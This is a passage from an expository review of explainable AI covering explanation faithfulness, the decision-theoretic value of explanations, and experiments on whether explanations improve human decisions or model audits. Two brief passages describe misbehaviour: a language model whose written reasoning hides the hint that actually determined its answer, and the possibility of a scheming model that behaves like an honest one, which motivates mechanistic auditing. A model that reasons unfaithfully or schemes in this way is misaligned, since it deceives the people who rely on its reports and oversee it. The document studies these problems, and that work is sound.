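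Li also offers mathematical guarantees. In these, an explanation is faithful if it is close to the true relationship between features and outcomes, whereas elsewhere faithfulness has meant accuracy about the model. Suppose an explanation E implies a distribution of cases Q, while the real distribution is P. Let f_E be the best available model for Q and f* the best for P. If the loss on each case is between 0 and B, then

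L(f_E) − L(f*) ≤ 2B √(½ D(P‖Q)),

where L is the average loss on real cases and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Li assumes that D shrinks to zero as the explanation approaches the truth. If so, a model that makes the best use of a nearly true explanation must be nearly as good as the best model.

This is only a loose limit on how badly the model can do. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, B is 1, and even a divergence of 0.02 allows an error rate 20 percentage points above the best model's. The theorem also doesn't show that the explanation improves anything, because a model trained without it may be just as close to the best.

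Li assumes the converse without proof, in order to infer a true explanation from good predictions: "a badly unfaithful explanation cannot, by accident, induce a near-optimal model". The two identical blood-oxygen sensors are a counterexample. If the outcome depends equally on both readings, an explanation that credits only the first is badly wrong, but a model that follows it predicts just as well as one that uses both. Li's proofs that faithful and useful explanations exist and that the method finds them both depend on this assumption. The claim that the method can find all such explanations also requires assuming that its possible end points already come arbitrarily close to every one of them.

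### Reasoning that a model writes before it answers

Chain-of-thought prompting has a similar problem. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, it helped GPT-3.5 classify translation errors and judge causes, but made it worse at recognising sarcasm and comic names. Even where written reasoning helps, it may not explain the model's answer. Li cites a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, as a warning against treating what language models write as an explanation.

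Written steps can improve an answer because the model uses them as input for what it writes next. Suppose a model is asked to multiply 17 by 24, writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and answers 408. We can test whether it used the first step by changing 340 to 350 and letting it continue. If it now answers 418, the step affected the answer, but if it still answers 408, it probably got the answer some other way.

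Reasoning can pass this test and still omit something that determined the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours option C, and the model argues for C without mentioning the note. If it chooses B when we delete the note, then the note determined the answer and the written argument was incomplete. Such notes will even raise the model's accuracy if professors are usually right. We can find the omission by deleting the note, but not by checking more answers.

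### Can a false explanation raise accuracy?

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018) gives a direct example of errors that barely affected performance. People explained why they had labelled a case as they did, and a program turned each explanation into a rule for labelling more cases. The program often misread the explanations. Simple filters removed over 95% of the incorrect rules, but on average about one in seven of the remaining rules was wrong. The resulting classifiers had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 46.6. When the researchers replaced the program's readings with perfect ones, the score was 46.8.

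People can benefit from false explanations too, as with the punctuation heat map. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) gives the example of telling a kindergartner that humans descended from apes. According to the paper, humans and apes strictly descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but the simpler account may better help the child understand evolution.

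A gain is better evidence of truth when it depends on the details of the explanation. In another of Li's experiments, GPT-4o predicted artificial credit scores from four features. Its typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with a version of the true formula whose weights were off by 10%, and 0.81 with the exact formula. If we didn't know the true formula, we could compare candidates this way and would have good reason to prefer the one with the lowest error. But we would be learning how the credit scores are determined, not how the model had been predicting them, because a model that had been using some other formula would give us the same result.

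If an explanation doesn't improve a model's predictions, that is weak evidence that the explanation is false. In the question-answering experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, the teacher's explanations were just as true for the student model with 16,000 examples as for the one with 250, but the model with more examples could learn the task without them.

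## How much can an explanation help a decision-maker in principle?

Guo and colleagues prove that, for any decision, someone who made perfect use of a case's features would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. The same is true of the student model with enough examples. Doctors and loan officers don't make perfect use of the features, so an explanation can still help them. But it can't raise their score above what perfect use would give, and researchers can estimate that limit before they run an experiment.

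### What a feature is worth

Guo and colleagues use the kind of decision problem that Hullman recommends, with actions a, possible states s and a scoring rule u(a, s). The prior p(s) is the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case. The signal v is what the decision-maker then sees, such as an X-ray or a risk score.

Their ideal agent knows how often each signal goes with each state. Without a signal, the best it can do is take the same action in every case, for an expected score of

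R∅ = max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s).

With the signal, it works out the new probability of each state and picks the best action for that case:

R_V = Σ_v p(v) max_a Σ_s p(s | v) u(a, s).

Nobody who sees only this signal can expect to score more than R_V. The difference R_V − R∅ is the value of information.

In their biopsy example, ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering it gets a fixed score, say 0.5, because then nobody finds out whether the patient has the disease.

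Suppose 30% of patients have it. A biopsy for everyone scores 0.3 on average and no biopsies score 0.5, so R∅ is 0.5. Now suppose that a feature of the X-ray splits the patients into a quarter who have a 90% chance of disease and three quarters who have a 10% chance. The ideal agent orders biopsies only for the first group and scores

¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0.6.

So an explanation of this feature can add at most 0.10 for a doctor who would otherwise score 0.5. Even a doctor who knew exactly which patients were ill would score only 0.65. A doctor who orders a biopsy for everyone could gain more, up to 0.3, but could get two thirds of that just by ordering no biopsies.

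The feature's value also depends on the scoring. With a score of 0.5 for no biopsy, missing the disease is as bad as a needless biopsy. If missing it is at least nine times as bad (a score of 0.1 or less), nobody can do better than to biopsy everyone, so the feature has no value.

When the right scoring is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest varying the threshold, which is the probability of disease at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile, and taking the lowest value of information that results. In this example, the lowest value would be zero unless the researchers left out thresholds of 0.1 or less and 0.9 or more. They would first have to decide which thresholds a reasonable doctor might have.

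Researchers can score a doctor's beliefs in a similar way. They ask for the probability of disease, take whichever action is best at that probability, and score the action. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that doctors can't expect to score higher by reporting anything other than their real estimate. But in the biopsy case, estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 get the same score because both lead to a biopsy. The score misses any improvement in a doctor's beliefs that doesn't change the decision.

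### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Let X be the features, Ŷ the model's output and Z an explanation computed from the two. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}.

An agent who sees only the features and the output can compute the explanation, follow any plan for choosing actions that uses it, and get the same score as an agent who is given the explanation. So the best plan with the explanation can't beat the best plan without it. It can't do worse either, because an agent who is given the explanation can ignore it.

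Guo and colleagues derive this from a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce the first from the second, perhaps by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the true state. Blackwell proved that a garbling is never worth more than the original signal for any decision. Because the definition allows noise, it covers LIME, whose explanations vary a little with its random sample.

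The same argument applies to the model's output. An agent who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from its risk score, however accurate, because the agent already knows how every combination of features relates to the disease. So Proposition 1 is hardly an objection to explanations in particular.

The ceiling is therefore the same for every explanation of this kind. Hullman calls it a property of the task, not of the method, so researchers can't use it to choose between SHAP and LIME.

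To compare methods, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal agent would do with the explanation alone, without the features. In the biopsy example, a chart that shows which group a patient belongs to is worth the full 0.10. A heat map that highlights the same part of the lung for everyone is worth nothing by itself, but it might show a doctor where to look. Guo and colleagues accept that this ranking may not match how useful the methods are in practice.

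### How explanations can help people

Suppose the feature is a faint shadow on the X-ray, and a doctor notices it in only half of the patients who have it. She orders biopsies for those patients, who are an eighth of the total, and scores

⅛ × 0.9 + ⅞ × 0.5 = 0.55.

A heat map that highlighted the shadow every time could raise her score to 0.6, although everything it showed her was already on the X-ray. Hullman describes such explanations as "unlocking" information that people have but fail to extract.

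Another doctor might read the X-ray correctly but not reliably choose the best action, perhaps because he is short of time. He could follow the model when its explanation emphasises the features he would rely on, and otherwise decide for himself. This helps only if the model is right more often when its explanation emphasises those features.

Someone who knows nothing about how the features relate to the disease, or how often the model is right, can't make that judgement. Guo and colleagues conclude that this person needs an explanation that gives direct information about the true state, such as the probability that the model is correct.

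In each case, the risk score alone might have been enough. If the model gives every patient with the shadow a 90% risk, the doctor who misses shadows can reach 0.6 by trusting the score, and the heat map adds nothing. The heat map could help if she would otherwise ignore the score, or if she has information that the model lacks. For example, she may remember that one patient's shadow is a scar from an old operation. The heat map shows her that the high score depends on the scar, so she can discount the score.

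### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. The table gives their values for the doctor who notices half of the shadows, assuming that an explanation helps her notice 70%.

| Value | What researchers compare | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal agent with the features, and one with only the prior | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | An ideal agent with the doctor's decisions and the features, and one with only her decisions | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
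| Behavioural | Doctors with the explanation, and doctors without it | 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 |

The first two are calculations, and the third requires an experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend working through them in order and skipping the experiment if either calculation gives a small number. If the experiment is run, the calculations also help to interpret its result. Here, a gain as small as 0.02 is 40% of what the doctor could have gained.

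The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretic value, because people may start out scoring below 0.5, which anyone could get by never ordering a biopsy. But the doctor's final score can't be more than 0.6.

In another illustration, the task is to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa, from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the exterior material. These features reduce an ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. They reduce it by only 9 points if the agent already has a simulated human's estimate, so that estimate already contains most of the useful information in the features. The simulated human was a simple formula fitted to past sales, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about real estate agents.

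The human-complementary value depends on what someone's judgements reveal, not on how well they act on it. Suppose a doctor estimates a 40% risk for everyone with the shadow and 5% for everyone else. She never orders a biopsy, and scores 0.5. An ideal agent who saw her estimates would know exactly who had the shadow, so the human-complementary value is zero. But an explanation that convinced her her estimates were too low could still raise her score by 0.10. A low value is a good reason to doubt that an explanation will tell people anything new, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will help them use what they know.

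*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which online participants' decisions improved more when the AI had more information that their own judgements lacked. Their decisions also improved more when they saw a SHAP chart with a second chart showing how each feature affected the value of that extra information than when they saw a SHAP chart alone or no explanation. This suggests that an explanation designed around what people are missing may work better than one designed only to describe the model.

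### Estimating the ceiling from chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues also applied the biopsy scoring, in which a decision not to biopsy scored 0.5, to MIMIC, a collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they identified from two blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. In their view, this makes the task reasonable for testing explanations.

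They then trained a model to predict the disease from the X-rays and explained its outputs with LIME, SHAP and the two kinds of similar case. An ideal agent given only the explanation did better with similar cases than with LIME or SHAP. But even the best explanation alone was worth much less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the patient's features.

No doctors saw these explanations, so the result shows only how much they could help in principle. The score of 0.5 was chosen for demonstration, and the decision is artificial because a real doctor could just order the blood tests.

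The calculation has a more general difficulty with images because nearly every X-ray is unique. An agent that learned from the records could memorise which patients had the disease and get a perfect score. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and estimate how common the disease is in each group. They accept a grouping only if the agent does almost as well on held-out patients as on those it learned from.

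Grouping discards detail, so a radiologist who sees the whole X-ray might notice something that varies within a group and exceed the supposed maximum. An explanation computed from the whole X-ray could also contain information that an ideal agent can't get from the group. Guo and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend that participants in an experiment, too, see the grouped version. This makes the comparison valid, but radiologists don't diagnose patients from a group average. If doctors see the original images, 0.12 is an estimate of how much they could gain, not a firm limit.

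### When the calculation leaves something out

Proposition 1 assumes that the agent sees everything that goes into the explanation. A doctor who gets a risk score by telephone doesn't see the data behind it. If the explanation is that the patient's blood oxygen is very low, she learns a new fact that even an ideal agent could use.

The ideal agent also gets its probabilities from data, which can mislead about what will happen when people act differently. Such an agent would learn from the pneumonia records to send asthmatic patients home. The calculation would count this as perfect use of the records, and an explanation that led a doctor to keep those patients in hospital would seem to lower the doctor's score.

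To avoid this, the researchers would have to define the state as whether a patient would survive at home, but the records don't contain that information for patients who went to intensive care. Guo and colleagues accept that past data may be a poor guide to some decisions, such as whether to invest in a start-up that could disrupt its industry. They leave the question of what explanations can do in such cases to future work.

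The assumption about inputs and outputs can also fail when the unknown is a fact about the model. Guo and colleagues count summaries of a network's internal computations as explanations, as long as the input and output determine them. That condition holds on a hospital ward, because the same network computes the same activations whenever it gets the same X-ray. An ideal agent therefore can't learn anything more about the patient from the activations.

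In an audit, by contrast, an explanation can add information that the prompt and the output don't contain. One of Guo and colleagues' own studies uses two language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. An auditor sees a prompt, the text that one of the models wrote and an explanation based on a sparse autoencoder, and must say which model wrote the text. Suppose the two models write the same text. Without an explanation, the auditor can only guess and is right half the time. If some internal feature is active in 90% of the first model's runs and 10% of the second's, an auditor who sees whether it is active can be right 90% of the time.

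In that case the explanation isn't a garbling of the input and output, because it also depends on which model was running. Guo and colleagues don't mention this exception in the main text or the appendix, but it follows from how they set up the audit. Hullman writes that an explanation can at best help people extract what is already implicit in a model's inputs and outputs. That is true of the X-ray, but not necessarily of the audit. Leo Gao argues for studying mechanisms on the grounds that an honest model and a scheming one may behave identically, and his argument depends on this kind of exception.

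Researchers can fix the calculation by including the activations in what the ideal agent sees. That agent's score is then the ceiling, and Proposition 1 applies again. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so it adds nothing for an agent that can use the activations perfectly. It may still help human auditors a great deal, because they can't read thousands of raw activations.

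### Do people have to be able to check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when an AI advises someone on a particular case, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps the person verify the advice. They don't apply this claim to debugging or auditing a model.

Their best example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and highlights a path. People can quickly check that the path doesn't cross a wall, whereas without it they would have to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the path does cross a wall, that doesn't prove that there is no way through. Many hard problems in computer science are also easy to check, even though finding a solution may take extremely long.

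Even an AI that is usually wrong is useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that gets only 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and use their own judgement for the rest. Together they get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. The explanation doesn't have to show how the AI reached its answer. If an AI guesses that there is a way through a maze and finds the path afterwards, a person can still use the path to check the answer.

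This is compatible with Proposition 1. An ideal agent would see the solution to any maze immediately and have no use for the path. The path helps people because checking a solution is easier for them than finding one.

Most explanations don't make checking this easy. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer did praise the effects, but went on to call the film terrible. By contrast, if someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted article settles the question.

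Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. In five cases the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and those three also showed it when people saw just the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

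Fok and Weld proposed their theory to explain these results, and they decided themselves which explanations allowed verification. The type of task may also explain part of the difference, since the five successes involved mazes and questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involved predictions about people.

Complementary performance is also a high standard. A doctor who improves from 0.55 to 0.57 with a heat map doesn't meet it if the model alone scores 0.6. Sometimes nobody could meet it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) checks for this by calculating how well an ideal agent would do if it could only choose between the person's recommendation and the AI's. If the agent's information doesn't indicate which to prefer in a given case, it always follows whichever is more accurate overall, so the combination does no better than the more accurate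 of the two alone.

Guo and colleagues reply to Fok and Weld that an explanation can help without giving direct information about the answer, as long as people know enough to compare it with their own understanding. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 70%. SHAP charts look sensible to the doctor for 90% of the AI's correct outputs but only 60% of its mistakes. He follows the AI when the chart looks sensible and otherwise uses his own judgement. Following the AI gives him the right answer in 72% of all cases. The charts look odd in 16% of cases, and if he gets 70% of those right, that adds 11.2 percentage points, for a total of 83.2%. This is better than either of them would do alone, even though he never verified an answer.

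Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so they could say the charts allowed a little. But if every explanation that helps counts as partly verifiable, their theory can't predict which ones will help. A better reply is that an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons. If the charts looked sensible for 90% of the mistakes too, the same policy would get 79% right, and the doctor would do better to ignore the charts and follow the AI. So Guo and colleagues are right that explanations can help without verification, but whether they do depends on how often the AI's mistakes look wrong to the people using it.

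Fok and Weld also think verification is of limited use when chance affects the outcome, as when courts predict whether someone will reoffend. But people can make better decisions even when they can't verify anything. In the biopsy example, one in ten patients with a shadow is healthy, so no explanation of the shadow can establish that a particular patient is ill. Such an explanation can still raise a doctor's average score by up to 0.10.

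Fok and Weld's own view of when to rely on an AI supports this. They imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. They argue that we should judge the lender's trust in the AI by what the lender could have expected beforehand, so it would be a mistake to call that trust appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. By that standard, an explanation that gave the lender a more accurate estimate of the risk would have been useful in both cases.

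## Do people decide better when they are given explanations?

Researchers can calculate how much an explanation could help a doctor or lender, but measuring how much it does help takes experiments. On average, explanations have made little difference to people's decisions. When explanations seemed to help, it was often because people followed the AI's advice more. In one experiment, highlighting random words produced most of the gain that real explanations did.

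### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results measured in different ways, such as accuracy and errors, it used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Values around 0.2 count as small and those around 0.5 as medium.

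People working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The improvement over people working alone was 0.62 in the 142 results where participants saw an explanation of the AI's output and 0.65 in the 228 where they didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

It mattered much more whether the people or the AI were better at the task. When the people were better, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues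 suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and more on questions like this.

This is good evidence against the general claim that explanations improve decisions, but weaker evidence about any particular method. The analysis mostly compares different experiments, so it could miss a benefit if researchers tended to add explanations to tasks where an AI helps less. It also averages over many kinds of explanation, some of which may help while others do harm.

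Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, including language models. They used AI agents to find and read the papers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). This time, people improved significantly more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

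The newer result justifies more tests of explanations, but it isn't yet a reason to think they work. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. They examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in several ways. There could still be a real difference, because an explanation written by a language model, unlike a SHAP chart, can contain facts and arguments the user didn't have.

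### When people and the AI are equally good

An experiment isolates the effect of an explanation better if everyone does the same task with the same AI and only some people see the explanation. Even then, a gain can be misleading, because people can improve just by deferring to an AI that is better at the task than they are, whether or not they understand it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations seemed to help and found that the AI alone had nearly always done better than people with the AI. For example, when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online workers to estimate house prices, the workers were off by an average of $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with a model's help, but the model alone was off by only $200,000.

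Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people in each condition passed the screening. The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is its estimated probability of being right. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was highlighted phrases chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

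On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights for that answer gave 88%. The explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and phrases chosen by a person worked no better than LIME's.

When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data from the review tasks, the 95% intervals ruled out a gain of more than about two percentage points for every kind of explanation, so small samples can't explain the lack of a larger gain. In the beer review task, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers made people about two points less accurate.

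Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The averages hide the harm from accepting wrong answers, which is called over-reliance. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

These effects can nearly cancel out even if the second is much larger. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 1 point on those 42 and lowers it by 5 points on the other 8. Overall accuracy then rises by only 0.04 of a point (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5). On a hospital ward, where missing a disease may be worse than ordering a needless test, a change like this could do serious harm while barely affecting average accuracy.

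Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance by explaining both possible answers when the AI was unsure, and only its preferred answer otherwise. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they didn't become more accurate overall. This may be because the AI was still right on about 18 of the 25 beer reviews where it was least confident, so someone who disagreed more often without knowing which answers were wrong would usually become less accurate.

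Participants liked some of these explanations anyway. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's phrases, with both answers explained when the AI was unsure, called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

### A gain from random highlighting

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones made up by paid writers, a task that people are bad at. A simple program that gives each word a weight got 87% right. Each condition had 80 online workers, who each judged 20 reviews.

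| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The program's answer | 61.9% |
| Its answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Its answer and a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights | 72.5% |
| Its answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap looks like a success, since it raised accuracy by 10.6 points over the program's answer alone. But Lai and Tan also gave some participants the program's answer with a heatmap of randomly chosen words. Guo and colleagues calculated how much each explanation added:

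- Real heatmaps added 0.10 to accuracy, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.13.
- Similar reviews added 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11).
- Random heatmaps added 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

The control group for these figures saw the review and the program's answer but was not told how accurate the program was. This follows from how Guo and colleagues define the effect, and it fits the table, where the differences from this group are 10.6 points for real heatmaps and 7.8 for similar reviews. The heatmap group did 21 points better than people who saw only the review, but about half of that gain came from seeing the program's answer.

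Random highlighting seems to have helped by making people follow the program more. Participants gave the same answer as the program 73.4% of the time with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones. Suppose someone agrees with the program in a share t of cases but can't tell when it is right. This person is correct when they agree and the program is right, or when they disagree and it is wrong, so their accuracy is

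0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) = 0.13 + 0.74t.

That gives 67% for random heatmaps and 71% for real ones. The actual figures were about 69% and 72.5%, so participants could have done almost as well without judging individual answers. With real heatmaps, they didn't follow the program significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Participants were easy to persuade in other ways too. Those falsely told that the program was only 50% accurate still did better than people who saw its answer with no statement about its accuracy. This advantage disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

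The random heatmap improved decisions in a real experiment, even though it contained no information about the program or the review. This is a serious problem for the view that any method which improves decisions is a good explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg's heatmap was imaginary, and it at least gave users some information about whether to trust the output, because it highlighted punctuation when the model was wrong.

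Random highlighting explained nothing, but it was useful here because the program was more accurate than the people. A method that makes people follow a program more often, regardless of the program's quality, is a form of persuasion, and it can also make their decisions worse. If the program were right only 40% of the time, the same person's accuracy would be 0.6 − 0.2t, which falls as they follow the program more.

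A better reply is to compare the real heatmaps with something other than no explanation. They added only about 0.03 over random heatmaps. Participants followed the program significantly more with the real ones, so which words were highlighted had some effect, but most of the gain didn't depend on it. The real heatmaps added nothing over one sentence about the program's accuracy. A gain over no explanation is therefore weak evidence for an explanation method until researchers have also tested a meaningless explanation and a statement of how reliable the model is.

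### Placebo explanations for choosing a model

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a meaningless explanation as a control. Their 796 online participants chose which of two models would better predict the prices of Airbnb listings. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate.

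Each participant made ten choices using bar charts that showed how important each feature was. The bars came from SHAP, from the coefficients of a ridge or lasso model, or from random numbers. Half the conditions used 19 features and the others used 27. The table shows how often people chose the better model.

| Source of the chart | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
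| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo group, who saw random charts, chose correctly 60.2% of the time with 27 features, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing shown. That rule gave the right answer for 6 of the 10 listings with 27 features, and for 5 of the 10 with 19. Participants given SHAP chose correctly 69.5% of the time, a gain of about 9 points over the placebo group. Without that group, the gain would have looked like nearly 20 points over guessing.

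This is still evidence for SHAP, but the result depended on the data. With 19 features, SHAP was only 3 points better than random numbers. Ridge coefficients, which many researchers consider easy to interpret, were 13.5 points worse than random numbers with 27 features. The choice of listing also affected people's answers more than almost anything else in the experiment, so a study that used only a few listings could easily have reached a different conclusion.

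Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people can better predict a model's output when the model uses fewer features. Dinu and colleagues contrast this with their Airbnb experiment, in which the number of features on the chart had no clear effect on whether people chose the better model. The two findings are compatible, because someone may be able to work out what price a simple model will give without knowing whether that price is likely to be right.

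### Were the tests fair?

Explanations had room to improve decisions on the beer reviews, because people with the AI's answer and confidence still got 11% wrong. Defenders of explanations can say that some other tasks left no room for improvement. Guo and colleagues estimate that the explanations of the beer reviews contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements lacked. With the hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, so explanations could add more.

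That plausibly explains why the two experiments differ, and Guo and colleagues think their method would have predicted the failure. But they did the calculation after the results were known. Random heatmaps also improved decisions on the hotel reviews without supplying any information, so the amount of missing information can't fully explain the results.

Another defence is that participants may not have known how the researchers would score them, which is why Hullman wants researchers to state the scoring rule. This defence doesn't fit the review experiments well, because Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each correct answer and told them after every review whether they were right. They also paid a bonus of 50 cents for getting more than 90% right and a dollar for more than 95%. Nobody could earn either bonus by copying the AI.

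Lai and Tan also paid for correct answers, but the people who saw heatmaps didn't know how accurate the program was. Not knowing this did hold people back, since their own accuracy rose from 61.9% to 74.6% when Lai and Tan told them the program's accuracy. This result doesn't help the case for explanations much, because one sentence was enough to give people the missing information.

Finally, an explanation may serve some other purpose, such as finding faults in a model, so a method that fails to improve decisions in one trial may still be useful. But researchers often cite better decisions as a main reason for explaining models, so it is fair to test that claim. Anyone who defends a method on the grounds that it serves another purpose also needs evidence that it does. Dinu and colleagues modelled their task partly on the experiment in which people used LIME to choose the better classifier,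 and they got much less encouraging results.

### When explanations help

Explanations can help people resist bad advice if the mistakes are easy to see. On the book reviews that the AI got wrong, people were about 5% more accurate when they saw an explanation of its answer than when they saw only its confidence. The opposite happened on the other two tasks. Most people working alone had judged these book reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. The AI was wrong about so few reviews that overall accuracy barely changed.

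Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Whether they do may depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Suppose someone earns five cents for each beer review they judge correctly, and a careful check makes them 10 percentage points more likely to be right. The check then earns them half a cent on average, ignoring bonuses. If it takes an extra 17 seconds, about as long as people spent on each review, it pays about $1 an hour. Participants earned nearly $16 an hour on average, so it may make sense for them to accept the AI's answer and move on.

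If an explanation cut the time for a check to two seconds, the same half-cent would work out to $9 an hour. The path in Fok and Weld's maze makes checking quick, but highlighted praise in a review doesn't. On this account, over-reliance is partly a reasonable response to the time checking takes, so higher stakes might reduce it without changing the explanation.

People may also do better if they can correct the analysis behind an AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which physical therapists reviewed a system's analysis of each patient and gave feedback on particular features, which the system used to make a new assessment. The new assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the system alone. The therapists could add what they knew about the patient without deciding whether to trust the final answer. But these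 figures don't show how much seeing the analysis helped, because the therapists might have given equally useful feedback without it.

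## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods at tasks about a model?

A doctor who uses a model to read X-rays wants the right diagnosis and may not care how the model works. A developer or auditor may want to change the model or learn something about it, such as whether it relies on a watermark on the X-rays. Explanation methods should help more with these tasks than with diagnosis, because they explain models. But anyone who has the model can also run it on more inputs or fit a simple classifier to its activations, so an interpretability tool adds little if it can't beat these simpler methods.

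### What a SHAP score can't settle

People often want to know how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether changing a watermark would change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and some similar methods can't reliably answer such questions.

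The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the average output over some reference cases. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference case to the case being explained. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME or to plain gradients.

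The problem is easiest to see when a model uses only one feature, because that feature's SHAP score is the output minus the average output. Suppose two lenders' models use only income. Both give an applicant who earns €30,000 a 60% chance of approval, and both average 50% over all applicants, so income scores +10 percentage points in each. But if the applicant earned another €1,000, the first model might give 65% and the second 55%. An applicant who takes the positive score to mean that earning more would help is wrong about the second lender.

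Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near a given case, some model behaves that way and receives that score. They assume only that the features can take many values, that the reference cases aren't all close to the given case, and that the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are.

They also define what it means to do no better than random guessing. Suppose someone uses SHAP scores to decide whether a model's output falls as income rises. Sensitivity is the chance that they answer yes when it does fall, and specificity is the chance that they answer no when it doesn't, each for the model on which they do worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. Always answering yes gives 1 and 0. Any way of guessing without looking at the scores makes the two add up to 1. The theorem is that every rule based only on the scores has

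specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no rule can guarantee more than a guess.

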